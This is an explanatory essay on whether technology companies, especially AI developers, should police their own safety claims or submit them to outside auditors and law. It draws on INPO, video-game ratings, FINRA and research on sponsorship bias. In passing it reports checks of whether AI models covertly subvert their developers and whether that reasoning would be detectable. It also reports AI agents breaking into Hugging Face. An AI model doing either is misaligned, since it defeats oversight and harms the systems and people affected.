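# Self-Regulation and External Scrutiny of Technology Companies' Safety Claims

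## Safety claims and who checks them

A safety claim is a company's statement that a product, or the way the company builds and uses it, carries no more than some level of risk. Carmakers, drug makers, social media platforms and companies that build large AI models all make such claims. Much of the current debate is about the AI companies, because their products change every few months and few laws yet require them to prove their claims. An aviation authority must approve a new aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it, but in most places a company that has trained a new chatbot can test it, decide that it is safe enough, publish its reasons and release it without outside approval.

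Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. External scrutiny means any check of a safety claim by people the company does not employ or control. People disagree about how much external scrutiny a company owes the public, what form it should take, and whether the law should compel it.

### What a safety claim contains

If a company advertised a chatbot as "safe for teenagers", nobody could show that the claim was false, because it specifies almost nothing that a test could check.

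| Part of the claim | What the slogan leaves open | One way to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which version, with which filters? | The March version, in the phone app, with the teen filter on |
| Harm | Sexual content? Bad medical advice? Emotional dependence? | Replies that encourage self-harm |
| Conditions of use | What ages and languages? How long a conversation? | Users aged 13 to 17, in English, in conversations of up to 50 messages |
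| Level of risk | None at all? Less than a rival product? | Fewer than 1 such reply in 10,000 conversations |
| Evidence | Tests, complaints, or the company's opinion? | 10,000 test conversations with no such reply |

The filled-in claim is much less attractive as advertising. A parent can see that the company promises nothing about Spanish, or about the chatbot's effect on a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to it for four hours a night. A statistician can see that the evidence falls short. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean conversations are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, three times what the company claims. The company would need about 30,000 clean conversations to support its claim, and even those would help only if they resembled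 real ones.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should hold only for the version, users, setting and limits that the evaluator wrote down. If a company updates its chatbot in June, the result of a March test needs to be reviewed.

Companies and their readers also tend to treat a modest safety claim as a much stronger one. The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* separates four claims that someone might make after 10,000 tests without a failure. They are that no failure was seen, that the model passed the test suite, that the system will not fail in use, and that it cannot fail. The tests establish only the first two. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher at the think tank CSET, borrows two questions from graduate school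 journal clubs and asks what a safety evaluation measured and what claims that measurement supports. AI companies accept at least part of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

Companies' safety claims can be specific enough for outsiders to check. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to let the testing organisation Apollo Research examine four claims about whether its models covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of them, that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This claim describes what has happened inside the company, so an outsider with the right records could find it false. Another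 claim, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, is a prediction and much harder to establish.

### The conflict of interest and the information gap

A company that judges its own safety claim gains from a favourable answer, because delaying a release could lose it sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes how it puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. Even if nobody lies, each decision about which harms to test for, when to stop testing and how to word the result can slightly favour release. The paper adds that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, which would remain a problem even without the financial incentive.

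The conflict also affects competition between companies. A company that has done no testing can publish the same safety claim as a competitor that paid for months of it. If customers cannot tell the two companies apart, the testing adds to the competitor's costs without giving it a commercial advantage.

The company usually holds most of the evidence too. Testing an AI product well takes data, logs and access to the model. Kalkar and colleagues observe that because developers hold these, they largely decide what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays, and what the public hears about it. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote that paper, had said at a workshop two years earlier that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that most of the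 people who know how to assess the most capable models, known as "frontier" models, also work for the companies that build them.

An outsider with an ordinary account can talk to the chatbot for teenagers and read its replies, but can't see the training data, the complaints or the internal test that went badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that testing only a model's outputs misses risks that deeper access would reveal.

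The company's interest in the result would matter less if the evidence were public, because a rival or a graduate student could repeat the analysis. Secrecy would also be less of a problem if a disinterested body held the evidence. Currently, the public has to rely on the company, which has the most to gain from slanting the results.

Safety evidence can be missing from public view for reasons other than concealment. Some of it should stay private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that part of the evidence would help malicious actors and part is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside checking, agree that many details are legitimately confidential. Developers also don't know everything about their products. The school or hospital using a product holds the information about what the product does there, according to Kalkar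 and colleagues, and often nobody collects it.

### Kinds of check

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency, classifies checks by who performs them. The first party is the product's maker, and the second is the purchaser or user, such as a school district that tries a chatbot before buying it. A third party is an independent body with no interest in the transactions between maker and buyer. Government is a separate category because it checks whether products meet legal requirements.

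In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator of its models. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is therefore a second party under NIST's definition, although it is filling the role of a third party.

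The words for what checkers do are easy to muddle, and companies and journalists often use them interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues offer definitions that keep them apart:

- Evaluation measures what a product, a model or an organisation does. Counting how often the chatbot encourages self-harm is evaluation, whoever does the counting.
- Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. A checker who obtains the records and confirms that the company really did run 10,000 tests, with no failures left out, has verified something.
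- An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, which reports whether an organisation's claims are accurate and whether it meets the applicable standards. An independent audit is one that a third party carries out. An auditor of the chatbot company would read the test records, interview staff and ask who had the power to delay the release.

The confidence an audit justifies depends on what the auditor saw and what it took on trust, and an assurance level grades that confidence. By these definitions, most outside checking of AI has been evaluation rather than auditing. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that auditing in their full sense of the term did not yet exist for frontier AI.

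Self-regulation also comes in several forms. A single firm can write its own rules and answer to nobody else for keeping them. Firms can also form a body that writes shared guidance, as several AI developers have done with the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside checks "in appropriate contexts", as a complement to companies' internal safety work. Or private bodies can do the daily work while the state keeps a legal power to step in when the private arrangement fails. Auditing of American companies works roughly this way. Private firms audit the accounts, and since 2002 a non-profit board created by statute has set the auditing standards, inspected the audit firms and disciplined those that misbehave.

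### Where AI companies make their claims

AI companies make their formal safety claims in three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangers the company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model turns out to be capable of causing them. A system card accompanies a particular release and describes the model's properties, test results and known risks. A risk report gives the company's evidence and reasoning about how dangerous its models are, and may cover models that the public cannot use.

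The framework is largely a promise about conduct, so reviewers check it by looking at what the company did. A system card mostly reports measurements. A risk report is an argument, and a reviewer can accept every number in it and still reject the conclusion. This makes it the most interesting of the three to check. It is also the hardest, because the published version may omit important evidence. When the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text, and METR assessed both the report and the company's stated reasons for the redactions.

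### The outsiders

METR is the best-known of the non-profit evaluators. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. The British institute also studies the tests themselves. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues compared 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and reported that the benchmarks overlap heavily, which makes a combined score hard to interpret.

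Academics have more freedom to choose what they study but less protection when they do the research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer fully protected outside researchers and that company policies often discouraged their work. Commercial checkers range from Accenture to specialists such as Gray Swan, which writes its own tests, runs them on new models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Journalists rarely test models, but they can report what employees tell them and what companies would rather leave out. Campaign groups grade companies in public, as the Future of Life Institute does in its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

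Since autumn 2026, some outsiders have worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an embedded evaluator as an outside assessor with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model's development and talk to the staff who build it. Such access usually comes with conditions on publication. A veto would let the company block a report, while a redaction right lets it remove information before the report is published. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the company no veto over METR's published conclusions. However, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

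### Moral duty and legal duty

A company's duty to accept scrutiny can be moral or legal. A moral duty is a reason to act whether or not a court would enforce it. The usual argument for this moral duty is that the company asks people to rely on its word about a risk that they will bear and cannot check. A company that ignores it may face criticism, resignations and lost customers. Breaching a legal duty brings fines or court orders. To create a legal duty, a legislature must settle matters that a moral argument can leave vague, such as which companies the duty covers and who counts as independent.

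People can consistently accept the moral duty and oppose the legal one, perhaps because they expect a statute to lock in today's immature tests. A public promise creates a duty somewhere between the two. Under the White House accord of 2026, AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and a company that breaks such a pledge does wrong even if it breaks no law.

For most AI safety claims, companies still have only a moral duty to allow outside checks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that safety testing depends on companies voluntarily working with outsiders. The law has begun to change, but unevenly. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, while a California law passed in September 2026 lets the state approve qualified checkers but does not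 require any developer to use one. An older legal duty, called substantiation, requires advertisers to hold adequate evidence for a claim before making it, but does not by itself require an outsider to check that evidence.

Five positions have formed around these questions:

- Defenders of self-regulation hold that the people who build a product understand it best and can change their tests as quickly as the product changes.
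- Those who want scientific standards hold that a company should publish its methods and results in enough detail for outsiders to criticise and repeat them, and should claim no more than the results support.
- Supporters of confidential audit hold that much of the evidence cannot safely be public, so independent experts should examine it in private and publish their conclusions.
- Supporters of a legal duty hold that scrutiny which a company can refuse or cut short will fail when it matters most, so the law should require it and punish evasion.
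- Critics of outside evaluation hold that the tests are too weak, and the testers too dependent on the companies, for a favourable report to deserve the trust that the public will place in it.

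## The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation can accept that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product. But they argue that an outside judge would know less about the product, that a law would arrive late, and that either could cause harm of its own.

The engineers who trained a model know what data went into it, which tests it failed and what they changed afterwards. An inspector who arrives a month before release has to learn most of this from them. President Trump relied on this argument in September 2026, when six AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

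Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Within months, developers were making models much more capable by letting them reason for longer before answering, and this computation doesn't count toward the threshold because it happens after training. The European Commission can revise the number, but a company that found the same flaw in its own policy could fix it in a week. In the United States, Duball reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, described the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI as "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology. If Congress had enacted those proposals, companies might still be complying with them.

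Developers who must pass an outdated test will train their models to pass it, so scores can rise while the danger it measures stays the same. Staff who might have looked for new dangers will be busy with the old one.

Secrecy is another reason to keep safety testing inside the company. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains much of what a weapon-maker would want to know. Giving outsiders the test or a copy of the model increases the number of people who could leak it.

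Companies also have their own interest in avoiding disaster, because a developer whose product hurts people can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and that OpenAI faces a class action because its AI agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face. This incentive works best when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace to one product, so it works badly for rare catastrophes. No customer would notice weak safeguards against bioterrorism until someone exploited them, and the damages could then exceed everything the company owns.

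Finally, compulsory standards can protect large companies from competition by small ones. If every new model needed a $5 million audit, Google could easily pay for it, while a start-up might have to close. People who hold this view expect big developers to welcome such rules and help write them.

### How an industry polices itself

The more serious proposal for self-regulation is for companies to hold one another to shared rules, because a company that writes its own can drop them the first time they lose it a sale. Companies have reason to enforce shared rules when one company's failure hurts them all. After a plane crash, for example, some passengers avoid flying altogether, even with airlines that had nothing to do with the crash.

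Even when companies share the exposure, each would prefer to leave the precautions to its rivals. An industry body therefore needs to control something that companies can't do without, or the careless ones will stay outside it. It also needs inspectors who can tell whether members keep the rules. Peers make good inspectors because they know where people in their trade cut corners, although they may go easy on a company that will inspect them next year. Elon Musk proposed a version of peer inspection for AI in September 2026. He wanted the leading American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

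The body must also be able to impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping a month of tests and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. The penalty must then exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake before realising it, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

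The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, called on the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Before the end of the year, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the companies' view that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's liability insurance covers.

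INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other power companies, spends around two weeks watching and interviewing operators and looking for practices that fall short of the best in the industry. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes how its president showed them, company by company, to the chief executives at an annual meeting, where an executive with a bad rating had to face peers who knew that his plant was endangering theirs.

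Besides embarrassing the owner, a poor rating makes a plant more expensive to insure, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The owner can't decline the insurance because federal rules require it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backed up INPO's peer pressure. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, that pressure was not enough on its own. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but its managers changed little. In 1987 the Commission shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, which helped to remove the company's two top executives early in 1988.

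Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell by more than half during the 1980s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Commission also tightened its rules in those years. But the record shows that a confidential system of peer inspection can operate for decades alongside a public regulator, and that competent engineers on both sides thought it worth having.

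### Video-game ratings

The American video-game industry began rating its products because senators threatened to have the government do it. At hearings in December 1993, senators criticised violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, and they soon introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission if the industry failed to act. Publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994.

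A publisher seeking a rating for a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about the game's content and submits footage that includes the most extreme scenes. At least three trained raters with no ties to the industry review the material, and the board assigns a rating such as T for teenagers or M for players aged 17 and over. If the publisher dislikes the rating, it can edit the game and submit it again. Publishers can face a fine of up to $1 million for hiding content.

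No law requires video game publishers to have their games rated. However, Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo require a rating for games on their consoles, and most large American retailers refuse to stock unrated ones. A publisher that left the rating system would lose most of its market.

In 2005 players found a sex scene that the publisher had disabled but left in the code of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* without disclosing it. The industry's rating board changed the game's rating from M to Adults Only, and the big retail chains stopped selling it. The penalty was quick and expensive. But the raters had relied on what the publisher chose to show them, so it took outsiders to find the scene.

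The best evidence on the system comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy M-rated games.

| Year of the FTC's survey | Children who managed to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

In the 2012 survey, 24% of the children got into an R-rated film, 30% bought an R-rated DVD and 47% bought a music CD with a parental warning, so game shops were stricter than cinemas or sellers of DVDs and music. The Supreme Court had cited the FTC's earlier findings in 2011, when it struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. That ruling removed much of the threat of legislation, but the next survey found that game shops had not become less strict.

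The figures measure only whether children could buy the games in shops. They can't show whether the ratings were accurate, or whether a boy who was refused a game got it from his older brother. The first row also counts against pure self-regulation, because the ratings had existed for six years by then and most children could still buy whatever they liked. Sales to children fell after a government agency began to measure them and publish the results.

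### Why these two systems worked

The government could have stepped in if INPO or the ESRB failed, and both bodies could make it costly for companies to leave, INPO through insurance and the ESRB through shelf space. An AI body would need similar leverage. Cloud computing companies, app stores and insurers might provide it, but the largest developers would be hard to exclude this way. Google, for example, owns both a cloud business and an app store.

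The members also gave up little by taking part. American power companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could explain a safer procedure to staff at a plant in Georgia without helping a competitor. Game publishers do compete, but they can describe the violence in a game without revealing trade secrets. AI developers compete for the same customers, and the records needed to tell whether a model is safe may also reveal how to build it.

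Failure was also fairly easy to recognise. It is clear when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and anyone who plays a game can see whether its rating fits. AI developers can't simply borrow such a measure, because people still disagree about what would be a good test of a dangerous model.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, put forward the most detailed plan for an industry body. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to establish a standards body that would test the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers.

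Under the plan, the body would define "frontier" models by their scores on a set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

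Several details of the proposal address objections to fixed standards. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy. It would design the tests with developers at first, then write secret ones that nobody could train for once it had enough expertise. Start-ups and universities whose models fell below the frontier would be exempt. The industry would provide most of the money, and Hassabis considers this necessary to pay for computing power and first-rate technical staff.

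A company that fears improvised government orders has a selfish reason to want predictable rules. In June, the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

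According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), other heads of AI companies wanted a different overseer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international body similar to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

### Whether FINRA is self-regulation

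FINRA, though called self-regulatory, relies heavily on federal law. Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act in 1938 to let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets, and discipline their own members. FINRA took over this role in 2007. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can put them out of business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. It also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can remove its directors.

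In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise unsupervised. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the American market would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

FINRA is only partly self-regulatory. The industry funds it and supplies much of its expertise, but the government compels membership and has final authority over the rules, so "delegated regulation" would be a more accurate name. The body Hassabis proposes would start close to self-regulation and become delegated regulation once its tests were compulsory.

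The body that the companies went on to discuss resembles FINRA less. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The companies tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

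| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Volunteers at first, later every developer of a frontier model for the US market | Undecided |
| Government's role | The SEC approves most rules and reviews penalties | Federal oversight | None |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion from the business | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are compulsory | None announced |

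The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A draft executive order then stalled. This followed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of the American reporting for a Chinese financial news site. The White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

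Without the government, the plan lacks some of what made the earlier systems work. 李 reports that the organisers did not expect Meta or many developers of open-source models to be in the first round of assessments, whereas every nuclear operator belonged to INPO from the start. American antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so rivals who coordinated a slowdown without government involvement could face legal action.

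Companies left out of the body also objected. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The old argument that incumbents use rules to shut out competitors counts against an industry body at least as much as against a law, because the three largest developers can set the entry conditions of a private body without hearing from small companies, as a legislature eventually must.

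By early December 2026, Hassabis's federally supervised body was still a proposal. The White House commitments had the firmest dates, but no means of enforcement. Trump called them "morally binding". Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six signatories had agreed to appoint an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors' work.

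If the federal government later decides to supervise an industry body, it will need an agency to fill the SEC's role. The Commerce Department's AI safety centre is an obvious candidate, but its independence is in question. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there were informally answering to a White House office.

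## The case for holding safety claims to scientific standards

Whoever judges a safety claim, whether a company, an industry body or a government agency, has to decide how much evidence is enough. People who want safety claims to meet scientific standards start from what a company owes to those it puts at risk. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A company that exposes other people to a risk owes them reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.
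2. If people will rely on a claim that a product is safe, the evidence for the claim should be stronger the more harm would follow if it were false.
3. Evidence counts as scientific only if people other than the claimant can challenge it.
4. A company therefore owes the public evidence that others can challenge, and owes more of it as its products reach more people.

### Why a company owes reasons

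Every motorist puts pedestrians at risk and nobody expects an explanation from each one, but motorists follow public rules with public reasons behind them, and most people who face the risk also impose it on others when they drive. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher based a theory of accident law on this reciprocity, arguing that people should pay for the harm they cause when they impose risks that others do not impose on them. A billion people who use a company's AI model pose no comparable risk to the company.

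A company can fairly claim that users accepted a risk by ticking a box only if they knew roughly what they were accepting, and the company holds most of that information. It can't make that claim about bystanders, such as a patient whose doctor relies on a chatbot.

The duty to give reasons also removes an incentive to stay silent. If only claims needed evidence, the easiest policy would be to release the product without making any.

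### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A careful person would want much better evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake "inductive risk".

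Suppose that releasing an unsafe product would do harm *H*, that holding back a safe one would lose benefits worth *D*, and that the evidence leaves a probability *q* that the product is unsafe. Release makes sense only if *qH* is less than (1 − *q*)*D*, so *q* must be below *D*/(*D* + *H*). If the harm is 99 times the lost benefits, the company needs to be 99% sure that the product is safe. If it is 9,999 times the lost benefits, the company needs to be 99.99% sure. By the same formula, weaker evidence is enough to justify releasing a product that could save many lives and do little damage.

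Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is a good reason for a company to state its uncertainty, but a company that releases a product has also decided to act.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists make judgments of this kind long before the final decision. In one of her examples, a study of rats exposed to dioxin, three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. With a borderline slide, a pathologist has to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed cancer. The people who grade a chatbot's replies face the same choice when it is unclear whether a reply encourages self-harm. If the company employs the graders, its own staff make hundreds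 of these choices before anyone calculates a failure rate.

### Evidence that others can challenge

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton named "organised scepticism" as one of the norms of science. Scientists as a group are supposed to examine a claim before they believe it, whoever makes it. Individual scientists can be much less sceptical. Ian Mitroff interviewed more than 40 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and reported in 1974 that many were strongly attached to their own theories. Science can still work because rivals attached to other theories look for these scientists' mistakes.

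Weapons laboratories can do good science in secret, but only when colleagues can see the data and are free to object. This suggests that science can do without publication but not without critics who have access and independence. Merton's norm therefore requires such critics, but doesn't settle whether they must include the general public.

A company could agree that a dangerous product needs strong evidence but still insist that its own unpublished tests provide that evidence. To answer this, supporters of scientific standards need to show that research tends to favour whoever controls it.

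### The funding effect

David Michaels, an epidemiologist, ran OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, from 2009 to 2017. In *Testimony of Professor David Michaels* (2021), he told a congressional committee that privately sponsored studies tend to produce the results their sponsors want. Scientists call this the "funding effect". He added that some manufacturers had commissioned studies of their products' dangers and refused to release them once they knew the results.

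The best measurements of the association between sponsorship and research findings come from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). The researchers found no significant difference for harms, but they had too little data to rule out a large one.

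Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the gap. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, notes that the sponsored trials even had better blinding, so they did more to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. He describes how a company can get a favourable result without breaking any rule, by comparing its drug with a weak rival, choosing a convenient dose or ending the trial early. Its own statisticians may analyse the data, and trials with bad results are less likely to reach a journal. A referee who reads only the published paper may find nothing wrong with it.

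Not every review finds the effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covered 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, and reported no significant link between funder and conclusion. However, 80% of the 40 industry-funded trials reached a positive conclusion, against 64% of the 11 independently funded trials. That gap is about as large as the one in the medical literature as a whole, but 11 independent trials were too few to distinguish it from chance.

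Research on technology companies may have a similar problem. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of the social media research in top journals has disclosable ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and most of those ties went undisclosed. Research with such ties also tended to focus on topics other than the effects of a platform's large-scale features. This pattern is hard to spot by reading papers one at a time, because individual papers don't show which questions went unstudied.

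Given these figures, a company can't reasonably assume that its own AI safety tests are free of the funding effect, though the figures don't measure how strong the effect is in such tests. Michaels considers disclosure of funding too weak a remedy because the conflict has already shaped the study by the time anyone reads the disclosure. He wants manufacturers to pay for research on the risks of their products without controlling it.

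### Whether the duty grows with reach

Under the formula above, a company with a billion users needs the same level of confidence as one with a thousand, because both sides of the formula grow with the number of users. A flaw would hurt a million times as many people, and a delay would deprive a million times as many people of the benefits.

The cost of a safety study does not rise in proportion to the number of users. A $1 million study costs $100 per user for a start-up with 10,000 users, but a tenth of a cent per user for a company with a billion. Because the results protect more people at the larger company, far more testing is worth paying for there. A popular product can also fail for all its users at once, which leaves no time to learn from the first people harmed.

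The number of customers is a poor measure of how many people a product could affect, though. If a small firm's model could help someone start an epidemic, everyone who might catch the disease is at risk. The duty should depend on how many people the product could harm and how badly.

### Friedman and Heath on what business owes

Some people reject the whole argument because they think a company has no such duty to the public. In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for the shareholders and should make as much money as they can within the law and "ethical custom". He thought an executive who spends shareholders' money on a public good is in effect taxing them without having been elected. On this view, if the public wants more safety testing than the law requires, it can change the law.

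Friedman also ruled out deception and fraud, so he would condemn a company that knew its safety claim was false. A company that sincerely believes its claim but has hardly tested it is a harder case, because it hasn't lied. Friedman's rule seems to allow such a claim unless custom forbids it.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually turns that pursuit into better and cheaper goods. This depends on certain conditions, including that buyers can tell what they are getting. Where they can't, a company can profit by selling something worse than customers think, and the usual justification for its profit disappears. Heath concludes that companies must not exploit such information gaps, even when the law allows it.

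A safety claim that customers cannot check is a clear example. The company can meet Heath's demand by providing evidence or dropping the claim, and neither requires charity.

Heath's argument is stronger than Friedman's, at least for claims that customers rely on to avoid serious harm. Friedman's defenders can reply that a company that tests properly will lose sales to one that doesn't. That pressure is a reason to want rules that bind every competitor. It also explains why a company is tempted to exploit its customers' ignorance, but it doesn't justify doing so.

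### What the standards require of a safety claim

A company that accepts the duty needs to know what would satisfy it. A safety claim that meets scientific standards has six features:

- A threshold fixed in advance. A company that sees its results first can always find a threshold that they meet.
- A test that measures what its name suggests. Researchers call this "construct validity". A model that refuses to write a blunt threat may still help a stalker who asks politely.
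- Enough trials, drawn from conditions like those of real use.
- A statement of uncertainty, usually a range around the result.
- Disclosure of unfavourable results. Suppose that a product is too dangerous to release, and that any one test has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. A company that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass that it could publish.
- Replication or review by people who would be willing to report a mistake.

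None of these guarantees that a product is safe. A company can meet all six and report that its product is dangerous.

### What a clean test record can prove

The example of the chatbot for teenagers used a statistical shortcut called the "rule of three." After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 is rounded from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996.

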